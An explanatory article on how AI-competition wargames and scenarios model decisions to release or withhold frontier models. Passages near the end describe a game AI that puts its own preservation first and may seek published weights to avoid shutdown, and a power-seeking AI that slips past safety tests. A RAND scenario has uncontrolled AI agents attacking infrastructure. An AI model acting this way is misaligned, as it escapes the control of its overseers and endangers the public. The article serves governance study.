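# How strategic simulations of AI competition model developers' decisions to release or withhold frontier systems

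## Wargames, scenarios and the meaning of deployment

A strategic simulation of AI competition is an exercise, written scenario or mathematical model for working out how the choices of rival AI developers and governments interact. It usually involves the US and Chinese governments and a handful of companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. People use these simulations to rehearse decisions they may face within a few years and to find consequences they had not thought of.

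Every such simulation must specify who can use the strongest model. A company that has trained one can keep it for its own staff, share it with chosen partners, sell access to anyone or publish the model itself. The choice affects how fast rivals catch up, what governments know and how soon the next model arrives.

### Kinds of simulation

In a tabletop exercise, people play the actors, such as the chief executive of an AI company or the American president. They state their moves in turns, and a facilitator decides what follows. The method descends from a game that two Prussian officers, father and son, devised in the 1820s to represent battlefield manoeuvres. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a wargame as a scenario-based model in which events "affect, and are affected by, the decisions made by the players". Players begin with a starting situation, roles and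 rules, and draw on their own knowledge. The exercise produces a story and the players' reasons for their decisions. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, place the tabletop exercise between the decision game, in which participants answer questions about a prompt for an hour or two, and the full-scale wargame, which can last a week and take a year to plan.

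Adjudication determines the consequences of a move in a wargame, and the UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes four methods. Suppose a player announces that her company will publish its best model. In free adjudication, the facilitator judges from experience how far this advances the rivals. In rigid adjudication, a rule written beforehand determines the result, for example that every rival moves up one level on a technology track. Semi-rigid adjudication lets the facilitator override the rule, and in consensual adjudication the players and the facilitator agree on a result. Under all four methods, the result depends on somebody's belief about how much a published model helps rivals, and the players then react to that result.

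An exercise is therefore better evidence of how people respond to a situation than of whether the situation would arise. The ministry itself cautions that a wargame can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable, and that different players will choose differently from an identical start. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* raises this problem for Intelligence Rising, the exercise that Gruetzemacher and his co-authors run. Its rules assume that extremely powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous.

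A written scenario has no players. One author or a small group starts from present trends and a set of assumptions and writes a dated course of events, deciding at each point what every company and government does and what results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues trace the technique to Herman Kahn at the RAND Corporation in the 1960s and to the oil company Shell, which used it to get through the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors. They consider it useful for preparing decision-makers for futures that are plausible but not likely. *AI 2027*, a 2025 narrative of a race to superintelligence, is a scenario of this kind. A scenario can follow a chain of causes in far more detail than an afternoon of play allows, but it has no opponent to make a move that the author would never have thought of.

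A mathematical or computational model replaces the people with equations or program rules. The modeller enters numbers such as each developer's starting capability, its rate of progress and the value of winning, and gets back results such as the chance of a disaster under each setting. The modeller decides how outcomes are determined when writing the equations, so nobody adjudicates while the model runs. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a model is expensive to set up but easy to repeat and vary, while a wargame is cheap to set up but takes a lot of decision-makers' time and is hard to repeat. A modeller can test what changes if rivals trail by twelve months instead of six by altering one number. A wargame facilitator needs new players and another session, and even then cannot be sure that the lag caused any difference in the outcome.

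Language models now make it possible to run tabletop exercises as computer simulations. In one experiment in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), a single language model took the place of the human participants in HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about responding to an AI incident. A game that may take a small group twenty minutes or more took under a minute on a consumer graphics processor. This speed makes it practical to repeat a game many times, but it doesn't show whether the language model decides as a minister or chief executive would.

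### Levels of access

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run, copy and modify the model. People without the weights can only send requests to someone who has them. There are four levels of access, depending on how widely the developer shares the weights or lets others use them.

| Level of access | Who can use the model | Who can copy it | Who learns that it exists |
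|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff, or some of them, and its own AI systems | The developer | Staff; outsiders only through disclosure, leaks or spying |
| Restricted release | Selected customers, testers or governments as well | The developer | Those selected, and often the public |
| Public release | Anyone, through a product or paid interface | The developer | Everyone |
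| Open-weight release | Anyone with enough hardware | Anyone | Everyone |

A withheld model is a finished model that the developer uses but does not offer to the public. It may be at either of the top two levels in the table.

Real cases are less tidy than the table. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. The report shows that the whole company might have access, or only a few teams or the leadership, and that other AI systems inside the company may be users too. A simulation that treats the company as one player misses these differences, even though keeping a model secret among five executives is very different from keeping it secret among three thousand employees.

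The version a developer uses internally can also differ from the one it releases. Developers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, and they train the public version to refuse some of those requests. Stix and colleagues point out that staff may therefore have access to abilities that paying customers do not. So even on the day of a public release, the public may not have access to everything the developer can use.

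The column on copying is accurate only if the developer keeps the weights secure. Anyone who steals them gains everything an open-weight release would have provided, without the public knowing. Unlike the other levels, open-weight release is practically irreversible. A company can close a paid interface overnight but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### What the law means by "deploy"

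In ordinary speech, a company deploys a model when customers get it, but legal texts often use the word more broadly. Stix and colleagues examined more than twenty enacted and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union, and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Some bills in the US Congress, including the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, explicitly count an entity that operates a system "for internal use" as a deployer. Colorado's AI Act defines deploying as using a high-risk AI system, and does not require the user to be outside the company that made it. The EU's AI Act distinguishes "placing on the market", which means making a system available to others for the first time, from "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use. Stix and colleagues interpret "putting into service"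 as including internal deployment.

The survey is an argument about what the words could mean and does not report how courts or regulators have applied them. Many of the texts were bills that had not passed. Colorado's definition covers only high-risk systems, so it may exclude a model that does nothing but write research code.

Two later laws aimed at frontier developers use the narrower meaning. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deploying as making a frontier model available to a third party. It excludes access that a developer grants mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate the model. The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, from the New York State Senate, begins its definition the same way. The governor signed that amendment in March 2026, and according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes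 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

California regulates the internal use of models despite its narrow definition of deployment. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the safety framework that SB 53 requires must also cover models that only employees use, including the risk that such a model gets around the company's own oversight. This requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The office may therefore learn of dangers from a model the public has never heard of, and few wargames allow for this kind of partial disclosure.

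The ambiguity matters as soon as players start to negotiate. Suppose they agree that nobody will deploy a model above a certain capability before it passes a safety test. Under the broad meaning, a company cannot use the untested model even in its own research, while under the narrow meaning it is only barred from selling it. A facilitator who has not asked the players which they meant will have to choose a meaning for them when one accuses another of cheating.

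### Capability and compute

To measure an actor's strength in AI, a simulation needs both how good the actor's best model is and how many copies of it the actor's computing hardware, or compute, can run at once.

A model's capability and the number of copies running have different sources and can change separately. A developer pays once to train a model, then pays again each time it runs. The International AI Safety Report, which Stix and colleagues quote, puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at an estimated $40 million and the cost of a single query at a few cents. An actor can run more copies of the same model by adding chips, or get a more capable model without more chips by stealing its weights.

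In a hypothetical example, two developers, Alder and Birch, have models that need the same amount of hardware per copy. Alder can run 10,000 copies and Birch 40,000, so Birch has 80 per cent of their combined compute. Alder has the better model, and each copy does as much routine programming as two copies of Birch's. Birch still gets twice as much routine programming done, because Alder's 10,000 copies only match 20,000 of Birch's. But Alder's model can also solve certain research problems that Birch could not solve even with another 40,000 copies.

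Alder can also change who has access to its model. If it sells access through a paid interface and customers take up half its hardware, 5,000 copies remain for its own work. Birch can then buy solutions to the hard problems, at Alder's price and for as long as Alder will serve it. If Alder instead publishes the weights, Birch runs the better model on its own machines and gets 80,000 units of routine work done against Alder's 20,000. It can also put four times as many copies on the hard problems as Alder can. Birch is now well ahead, even though neither company's hardware has changed and Alder's model is as good as before.

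A simulation that gives each actor one score for "AI level" cannot represent this, because it would show publication making the two companies equal. The example is still a simplification, since a better model often needs more hardware per copy, and the ten-thousandth copy working on a problem usually adds less than the tenth.

### Research that speeds up research

Inside an AI company, the most valuable job for those copies may be research on AI itself. Stix and colleagues describe a loop in which the company's model proposes ideas, writes the code to test them and runs the experiments, at first alongside human researchers. This work produces a more capable model, which does more of the research in the next round. The early steps have already begun. In 2024, Google was using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. The loop could eventually lead to an intelligence explosion, a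 rapid rise in capability that occurs because AI systems do the research that improves AI. In the popular version described by TIME, a company builds an AI as good as a human software engineer, makes a million copies and has a decade's worth of progress by the next morning.

Even a modest speedup in research from using a model internally changes what it means to withhold that model. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. If a model doesn't speed up research, six months of exclusive use sets rivals back by little more than the wait. If it doubles the pace, the developer makes twelve months of ordinary progress in that time while a rival working at the old speed makes six, so the gap between them widens by six months before the model is released.

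The size of the speed-up from automated AI research is disputed, and every simulation has to assume a figure or leave it to the facilitator. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, so a million automated researchers would compete for hardware with the experiments they had designed. Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told TIME that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion was overblown and unlikely.

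The loop also affects how much outsiders know. They have been able to follow AI progress partly by watching companies buy chips and build data centres. Stix and colleagues argue that an acceleration driven almost entirely by better software would need no such construction and might give no sign outside the company. The rivals and governments in a simulation could then be planning around the latest model on sale while its developer was already working with a model two generations newer.

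## Release as a player's move or a scripted event

In a simulation, a secret lead like this can arise because someone playing an AI company decides to withhold a model, or because the designers write it into the scenario beforehand. In Intelligence Rising, the players make the choice. In the "Day After" exercises of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, the designers decide what the developer has done, and the participants, who usually act as senior government officials, must respond.

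### A turn in Intelligence Rising

The game began as an unstructured role-play that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge tried in 2017, and it acquired rules at a five-day workshop in 2019. Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play two governments and two technology companies. In the introductory slides for new players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the companies are Tencent and Alphabet. Other games have used Microsoft and Baidu instead. A round lasts about half an hour and represents two years, so a game of four to six rounds covers eight to twelve years.

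Each team has scores for hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget, plus a stock of AI research capacity called "talent". Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that talent combines researchers, data and computing hardware in one number. The game therefore does not separate capability from compute, although the designers later added a separate mechanism for compute at a participant's request.

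In a typical round, Alphabet's players talk to the other teams and settle on a strategy. They assign all their talent, either to basic research or to turning finished research into products and capabilities. They also invent two actions, such as recruiting abroad or hacking Tencent, and make at least one of them public. Every team commits before learning what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together by rolling six-sided dice, counting each five or six as a success. Finally, the facilitator describes what has happened in the world, adjusts the scores and announces any new technologies.

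Those technologies form two tracks, one for language and understanding of the world and one for systems that learn by acting in increasingly complex environments. At level 1 of the language track, a team that completes the basic research, a "general language model", gains a point of talent. The team can then develop a product, "prompt continuation", worth a point of budget, and a capability, "automated propaganda", worth a point of soft power. Level 4 leads to radically transformative AI, the designers' term for AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team can build it as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the game defines as a system that pursues goals independently, or as Comprehensive AI Services, a broad collection of separate AI services.

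A team wins if it safely develops either form of radically transformative AI, or if one of its four scores stays three points ahead of the next highest for a full round. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team builds such a system without enough safety work. A final dice roll usually decides whether the system is safe.

### Selling a technology or hiding it

Alphabet earns money for developing a product. It can spend a point of budget on hiring talent, and with more talent it completes the next technology sooner. Company players therefore recruit, poach each other's staff and favour research that increases their capacity for further research, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues.

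Products also create "concerns", the game's term for the harmful consequences of AI applications, and unresolved concerns reduce global stability. Stability starts at seven out of ten and may fall to two or three by the fourth round. The company keeps the whole budget point while all four teams bear the loss of stability, so it has an incentive to launch a product even when doing so brings a collective defeat closer.

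The rules don't appear to include a separate step at which Alphabet decides whether to release a finished product to the public, and developing the product is what brings in money. A company that wants to withhold its research can leave the product undeveloped and move its talent to the next level, giving up a point of budget to get ahead faster. Restricted and open-weight releases don't fit neatly into the categories of papers, products and capabilities. A team could propose one as an action, and the facilitator would have to work out how much it helped rivals.

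A company can also finish a technology and hide it. Teams may keep their allocation of talent secret, and the facilitator then works out the result with them in private. Alphabet could secretly complete a research breakthrough and build on it in the next round, while using its one compulsory public action for something else. One example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues is Microsoft signing a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research is complete, then continuing in secret. A hidden product that nobody could buy should arguably not earn its point of budget, but the slides have no rule on this.

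How long research stays secret depends partly on dice rolls and partly on the facilitator. Rivals can use cyber power to look for hidden research. The facilitator can also choose when to end a team's lead by announcing that an outside group has made the same breakthrough, after which every team can build on it.

### Alphabet breaks an agreement

In one online game, Alphabet focused on research at first and used some of its budget to attract more talent. It then spent a round on products to earn the money back. China's team, which included an experienced player, invested heavily in secret cyber operations from the start. The American team worked for six game years on an agreement to stop most research on new capabilities and to share safety research, and all the teams eventually joined. Companies that nobody was playing had not signed, and the facilitator had them continue their capabilities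 research.

By then China was close to winning on cyber power. The Americans privately agreed to ignore it when Alphabet broke the agreement by researching cyber weapons. Alphabet went further and put its talent into human-level decision-making, the technology that unlocks AGI. The player was worried that an outside company would reach AGI first. He reasoned that if anyone was going to build it, it should be Alphabet, which had the most talent and had done the most safety research.

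He did the research openly, which he later considered his worst mistake. He had wanted to keep it secret but hadn't understood how secret moves worked, and once he had committed the talent he couldn't change the move. China responded with a military attack on Alphabet's headquarters and a cyberattack on its servers. Alphabet had only one point of talent left, and it rolled for AGI and failed. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, but China still won a decisive advantage through cyber power. It then spent years checking the safety of Comprehensive AI Services before fully deploying them, and the roll of a ten-sided die went in its favour.

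The players also explained their reasons, some of which were poor. An American player later regretted how easily he had given up on cooperation, and recalled being unable to respond for two minutes because his team had already used both its actions. Alphabet's disclosure of its secret AGI project is poor evidence about how real companies would act, because it resulted from a player misunderstanding the rules of the game. China's reaction to the disclosure is more informative, because its player acted deliberately and had prepared for it. Even so, the facilitator thought afterwards that Alphabet could plausibly have kept the project from the American government, and that a dice roll should have decided whether it did. A successful roll might have prevented the attack.

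### What three facilitators saw in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Three of the four authors ran the games. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form about what had happened, but forms exist for only 17 games. The fourth author, who ran none, gave each facilitator a summary of that facilitator's forms. Working alone, each facilitator then listed his answers to three questions, covering lessons for policymakers, recurring patterns of play and changes in his own views. In a joint session they grouped the answers into themes. The study therefore has few counts, and its descriptions of patterns as common rest on the shared recollection of three people.

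They recall that when teams made all their research public, a race between the companies almost always followed. Company players spent a lot of time telling governments that AI safety was important, but they put most of their own talent into advancing AI. They turned to safety near the end or tried to get governments to pay for it.

In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the option of waiting. The facilitators observed that no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew of the dangers before the game. "Deploy" here means putting the winning system into operation, not launching a product. The rules give a team little reason to wait, because the game is nearly over, a rival may finish in the same round, and the team gains nothing from a system it leaves switched off. China did spend years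 on safety checks in the game described above, but by then it had beaten everyone who might have overtaken it.

More than one team often reached radically transformative AI in the final round. This could happen after a breakthrough became public and several companies built on it at once. Each team then rolls separately for safety, and the world is safe only if every system is. If each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and the rolls are independent, the world is safe 80 per cent of the time with one team, 64 per cent with two and 51 per cent with three. In this game, a company that publishes its research may therefore increase the number of dangerous systems as well as the number of competitors.

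Secrecy was a weak alternative, because theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games. Teams could build up cyber power in private, and players who had neglected their defences were often shocked to lose a whole game's work in the closing rounds. Late in play, one bloc surprisingly often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power. The bloc with the stronger cyber power could then steal the other's research, sometimes even after the other side had pooled its defences. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from finishing.

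The companies also knew more than the governments and moved faster. Government players would still be working on misinformation or data governance while company teams were pursuing radically transformative AI. The gap in speed is partly an assumption of the game, because the designers built it so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments unless the governments regulate or invest in foresight early. Most government teams did too little of either.

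American company teams hid their actions from their government much more often than Chinese company teams did. The players for China and Tencent tended to sit at one table and plan their moves together, though nobody had told them to. This difference might reflect how the two countries behave, or it might reflect how Westerners imagine China, since most of the players came from Europe and the United States and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles.

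Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop radically transformative AI jointly, and cheating was common in those that did. The facilitator can secretly ask each signatory whether it will comply or try to cheat, and tells it how hard cheating would be given the teams' effort on verification. At least one team with substantial research capacity usually tries to cheat. The American government often partnered with its companies late in the game, but the companies frequently kept the final say over deployment while the government provided military protection. Games went best when states built trust early and agreed on rigorous inspection, although even then teams typically still faced a dice roll.

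Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their evidence. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and then wrote the study. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they exchanged experiences throughout, so their observations are not independent. They also judged some situations differently. Participants were mostly young, educated and affluent. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, which takes a strong interest in AI risk, and four were for AI companies. The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, to shake players' assumptions, and later found that the real pace was closer to the game than to their own forecasts. They also acknowledge that the game leaves out much of what start-ups and companies promoting open models have done, which matters a good deal for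 any conclusion about release.

### When the script decides for the developer

RAND had used the "Day After" method for studies of nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on information systems. The exercises in RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* took senior national security officials and industry representatives through an imagined conflict with Iran. The AI version, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), puts ten to sixteen people in a room for two hours. Participants play the president's most senior national security advisers, and the facilitator chairs the meeting as the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staff have prepared and recommend a response. In the second turn they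 learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse, and repeat the process. Some groups in the wider series use their own expertise instead of playing officials.

The designers fix both turns in advance. Participants can recommend that the government subsidise a company or shut it down, but none of them plays the company or can respond on its behalf. This design makes the exercise easy to repeat. Rich Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year and describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts the number of its simulations in the hundreds.

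*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario that comes closest to depicting a secret lead. The scenario opens with American intelligence indicating that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company tells the government that its system has crossed a performance threshold, claims that this is AGI and asks for direct support.

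Participants had no established way to test the claim, so they had to decide whether to believe the company and whether China could keep to its timetable. They also disagreed about what AGI was, which affected how much time they thought they had. Many favoured investing in American AI and loosening energy regulation, and some ideas they discussed would have given companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted faster and more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

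The company's unverified statement was enough to start a discussion about public money and secret data. A real company would know this and might exaggerate, or might stay silent to avoid government control. In Two Moonshots, the company tells the government about its breakthrough in all six groups' runs, so they don't show what happens when a company keeps a breakthrough secret.

In Robot Insurgency, participants know even less about the developer. The scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators establish that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. Participants still don't learn who built the agents or what the agents are trying to do. Smith and colleagues summarise four runs, the first in spring 2025.

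The players badly wanted to know whether China or a runaway AI was behind the attack. They considered an attack by China an act of war, whereas stopping a runaway AI would require China's help, and they thought it very hard to prepare for both. They looked for measures that would make sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and cutting off data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Once they learned that the AI agents were acting on their own, every group looked for ways to attack the agents and also wanted international cooperation, including with China. They asked for tools to trace an agent's origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Many noted that the people with the relevant skills mostly worked for AI companies.

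The scenario did not include a cause for the agents' appearance. They might have escaped from a company's internal research, or somebody might have built them from a model with public weights. A rule against open-weight release would help only in the second case. The groups could plan an emergency response, but they could not judge which decision by a developer had made it necessary. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and the rest were current or former government officials.

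### Crises after the model is out

Two later scenarios raise the question of access more directly, because people are already misusing AI when the exercise starts. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants, reported in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups try to obtain similar weapons.

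Participants disagreed on whether AI had made an existing danger somewhat worse or had changed it completely. The answer affects how much restricting models would achieve. If skilled people could make the virus without AI, limiting access to a model would only slow them down, and the government would do better to pursue the people. Participants debated whether to restrict models or concentrate on particular threat actors, and they worried that security measures could damage science and business. They most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be useful whichever side was right about AI and whether or not a developer had restricted its model.

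*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly supported and funded the company behind it.

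Here the officials knew who the developer was but could not assess its model independently. They had to rely on the company's voluntary risk assessment, which might be biased in its favour. Acting against the company would also have meant admitting that their policy had failed and harming a business they regarded as a national asset. Their proposals ranged from restricting access to FlowGPT to running simulated attacks on critical systems to find weak points. Afterwards they wanted the state to be able to evaluate models itself, and saw public funding and government contracts as ways to make developers share more information.

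The second turn introduced a competing model with the same abilities, public weights and few safeguards. Putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer would no longer stop the attackers, who could run the other model on their own hardware. This is the clearest case in the RAND series of a release decision changing what a government can do, but the designers made that decision before play began. A cabinet that shut FlowGPT down in the first turn might have driven its users to the open model or deterred the competitor from publishing it, but the script does not allow for either effect.

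### What a release decision looks like in each design

A person playing a company can explain why they withhold or launch a system, and can change course when a rival does something unexpected. Alphabet's player did both. His choice depended on how far ahead he thought other companies were, on a private understanding with the American team and on his confidence in Alphabet's safety work. Recording such reasons can reveal considerations that the exercise's designers overlooked, such as a government encouraging a company to break the government's own agreement.

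The players are also trying to win. A team may launch a product because its members believe a company would, or because the product is worth a point of budget. A facilitator could separate these motives by running some games in which products earned three points and others in which they earned none. If company teams behaved the same way in both, the points would be a poor explanation for their launches. The 43 games can't provide this test because the core rules hardly changed between 2020 and 2024. The games also never produced the same release twice, so two government teams that reacted differently might have been reacting to different events.

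RAND's scripts make it easier to compare how groups respond. Each of the six groups in Two Moonshots heard essentially the same claim from the same imaginary company, and each cabinet in the European exercises faced the same open-weight competitor. When groups respond differently to the same event, the difference comes mainly from the participants and the facilitator. A developer could use these responses to learn how officials might receive its decision. For instance, a claim of AGI may bring offers of money and data along with demands for proof.

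A scripted decision cannot show why a developer would make it. The company in Two Moonshots approaches the government because the designers needed a crisis, so repeating the scenario would not show that a real company is likely to do the same. Designers could still learn more by varying the script. Smith and colleagues suggest future runs of Robot Insurgency in which participants can quickly identify the attacker, to find out how much that ability helps. Designers could study release in the same way by giving half the groups a company that reports its breakthrough and the other half a company whose secret leaks out six months later. Comparing the groups would show how much early disclosure helps a government, but designers would need someone to play the company to find out whether it would disclose early.

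## The AI Futures exercise with and without public access

The forecasting nonprofit that published *AI 2027* runs a tabletop exercise in which a participant plays the AI, which can change how a decision to withhold a model looks. In one game, the leading developer kept its strongest AI private for a time, while in another phase the public also had frontier AI. A participant judged that the public's AIs made little difference to the outcome. Whether that would hold in other games depends largely on who owns the hardware and whether copies of one model count as a single AI or as many.

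### How a session works

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the nonprofit has run the exercise more than 30 times, with players including AI company researchers, congressional staffers and journalists. A session takes four hours and suits eight to fourteen people. The original version begins in April 2027, just after an American company has built a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs better than the best human engineers. China has stolen the weights and is running its own copy, and both sides are using the AI to speed up their research.

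The designers start there because it is the last period in their scenario that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They think major government intervention is unlikely before somebody automates the work of a research engineer, and that no AI company is likely to become secure enough to keep China out in the near future. China therefore already has the superhuman coder when the exercise begins, even if the company withholds it from customers. At that point, the two sides differ mainly in how many copies they can run and how quickly they can improve the model.

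Roles vary from session to session. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance's *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* announces a version that begins in January 2028, with an AI that works like a remote employee. Participants play the US government, the leadership and safety team of a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs. The facilitator, known as "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain. Each turn lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months. A session of three to four hours fits six to eight turns, so a game covers six months to two years, which is at most the time covered by one round of Intelligence Rising.

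Suppose the company's leader decides that only the US government may use the next model. The safety team might object that no outsider has tested it, a journalist might publish a leak, and China might attempt another theft. The person playing Reality would roll dice for the theft, tell the players what had become known, and move the calendar forward two months to the next turn, when the AI would be more capable.

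The Montréal organisers ask participants to do what the actors they play would realistically do, given what those actors know and want. A player who follows this instruction launches a product because she believes a chief executive would, so the result depends on how well she understands chief executives.

Reality also has to decide a great deal in half an hour. One player, whose AI Futures game lasted more than six hours, wanted accurate responses to people's creative strategies but felt that the game master only had time for quick, ad hoc calls. Outsiders have found it hard to learn how facilitators make those calls. In the comments on *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a volunteer who had found very little about the mechanics asked for a write-up. A comment on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asks the team to publish the rules.

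### Playing the AI

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, published in June 2025, Steven Adler describes an afternoon spent playing the role of the AI. Adler is an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*. About a dozen people sat around a conference table. The participants playing the American president and his chief of staff sat opposite Adler, and the man on his left represented the entire AI safety community.

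Each half-hour round covered a few months, during which Adler's character became more capable, including at training its own successors. Its abilities rose at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. A set schedule saves the facilitator from calculating progress, but it weakens the connection between release and research. If capability depends only on the date, a company that uses half its hardware to serve customers, as Alder did in the earlier example, doesn't slow down unless the facilitator decides it does. Players can still change the schedule, as they did in a different game by agreeing to a pause.

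Adler first rolled dice to determine his character's values. The designers leave this to chance because they believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so the first powerful AIs might share human values or might pursue something else. He rolled an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own preservation ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose.

To measure the effect of public access, a facilitator would have to use the same roll in every game. Otherwise, a better ending with public access might only mean that the group got a friendlier AI. The roll could also affect the release decision. An AI that puts its own survival first has a reason to want its weights published, since no company can switch off copies that strangers have downloaded. An AI with better values might argue against publication because it feared misuse. This is an inference from the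 rules, but participants could easily miss the possibility in an exercise where nobody plays the AI.

Adler points out that his plans were probably all worse than those of a real superintelligence, an AI better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The exercise may therefore understate what an AI could do with a large lead. One person playing the AI may also tend to treat a million copies of a model as a single character with a single plan.

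### One game, two levels of access

*Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, a running collection of short posts with readers' comments, is the source for the game with two levels of access. Kwa was one of the main authors of a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, on the length of tasks AI systems can complete. He had played the exercise once before. He kept his role and the other players' names confidential.

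In this version, China's leadership was competent and very worried about AI, and it considered both a global catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable. The other human players acted roughly as they expected their characters to act in reality. Play began about nine months before superintelligence. The AI player drew goals from a range that included aligned goals (those that match what humans intend), misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. The resulting AI was strongly power-seeking but kept to some ethical limits. The AIs won easily. The American companies' safety tests had missed the power-seeking because the companies mainly tested for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI would have avoided anyway.

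A participant's reply under the post describes the two phases. In one, the developer did not offer its frontier model to the public, and a single AI with nearly 50 per cent of the world's compute was far ahead of the rest. In the other, the general public had access to frontier AIs. According to this participant, the public's AIs didn't change the outcome much, although they could have if there had been a pause.

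The two phases were parts of one game, so they are much weaker evidence than two separate games would be. The players' earlier actions still affected the later phase, and the AI kept becoming more capable. If the AI had already secured its position before the public gained access, for example, the public's AIs could have changed little. The verdict is also one participant's impression, and it depends on what the players and the facilitator imagined the public would do. In the Montréal version, one person plays both the press and the public and has half an hour per turn to decide on behalf of millions of people.

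### Who had the compute

Another reply probably came from an organiser, since it ended by inviting a critical reader to join a future game. According to this reply, the AIs in OpenAI's data centres made up 20 per cent of the world's AI population at the start and slightly more than 50 per cent at one point. The five largest factions, meaning groups of AIs with a common goal, controlled about 90 per cent of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people.

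If the top five held 90 per cent throughout, the other four large factions began with 70 per cent between them, an average of 17.5 per cent each. OpenAI then had only slightly more AIs than its average large rival. At OpenAI's peak, the other four had less than 40 per cent between them, an average of under 10 per cent each. On this assumption, OpenAI's whole gain came at the expense of its large rivals, since the small actors kept their 10 per cent.

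During the game, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centres and removed much of the world's compute. Such strikes increase the share held by any company whose own data centres survive. If a company owns 20 of the world's 100 units of compute and strikes destroy 60 units belonging to others, its share rises from 20 per cent to 50 per cent. New chips also become more valuable because they add to a smaller stock. If factories in Taiwan add two units a month, their monthly output rises from 2 per cent of the world's stock to 5 per cent. Kwa noted this effect, and in his game the strikes suddenly made Taiwan even more important.

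These figures allow a rough estimate of the possible effect of release, although the estimate is an inference and was not part of the game. It assumes that the leader has 50 units of compute, the other four large factions together have 40, and everybody else has 10. It also assumes that the leader's model does either twice or ten times as much work per unit of compute as the model everyone else has. The table shows each group's share of all AI work, rounded to the nearest per cent.

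| Situation | Leader | Other four large factions | Everybody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader withholds a model twice as productive | 67% | 27% | 7% |
| Leader withholds a model ten times as productive | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| Everyone runs the leader's model | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Release removes the leader's advantage in quality, and small actors gain more from release when that advantage is large. With a tenfold gap, their share rises from 2 to 10 per cent, but no further because they still have only a tenth of the hardware. The large rivals' share rises from 7 to 40 per cent, so a company that publishes its best model in this scenario mostly strengthens its biggest competitors.

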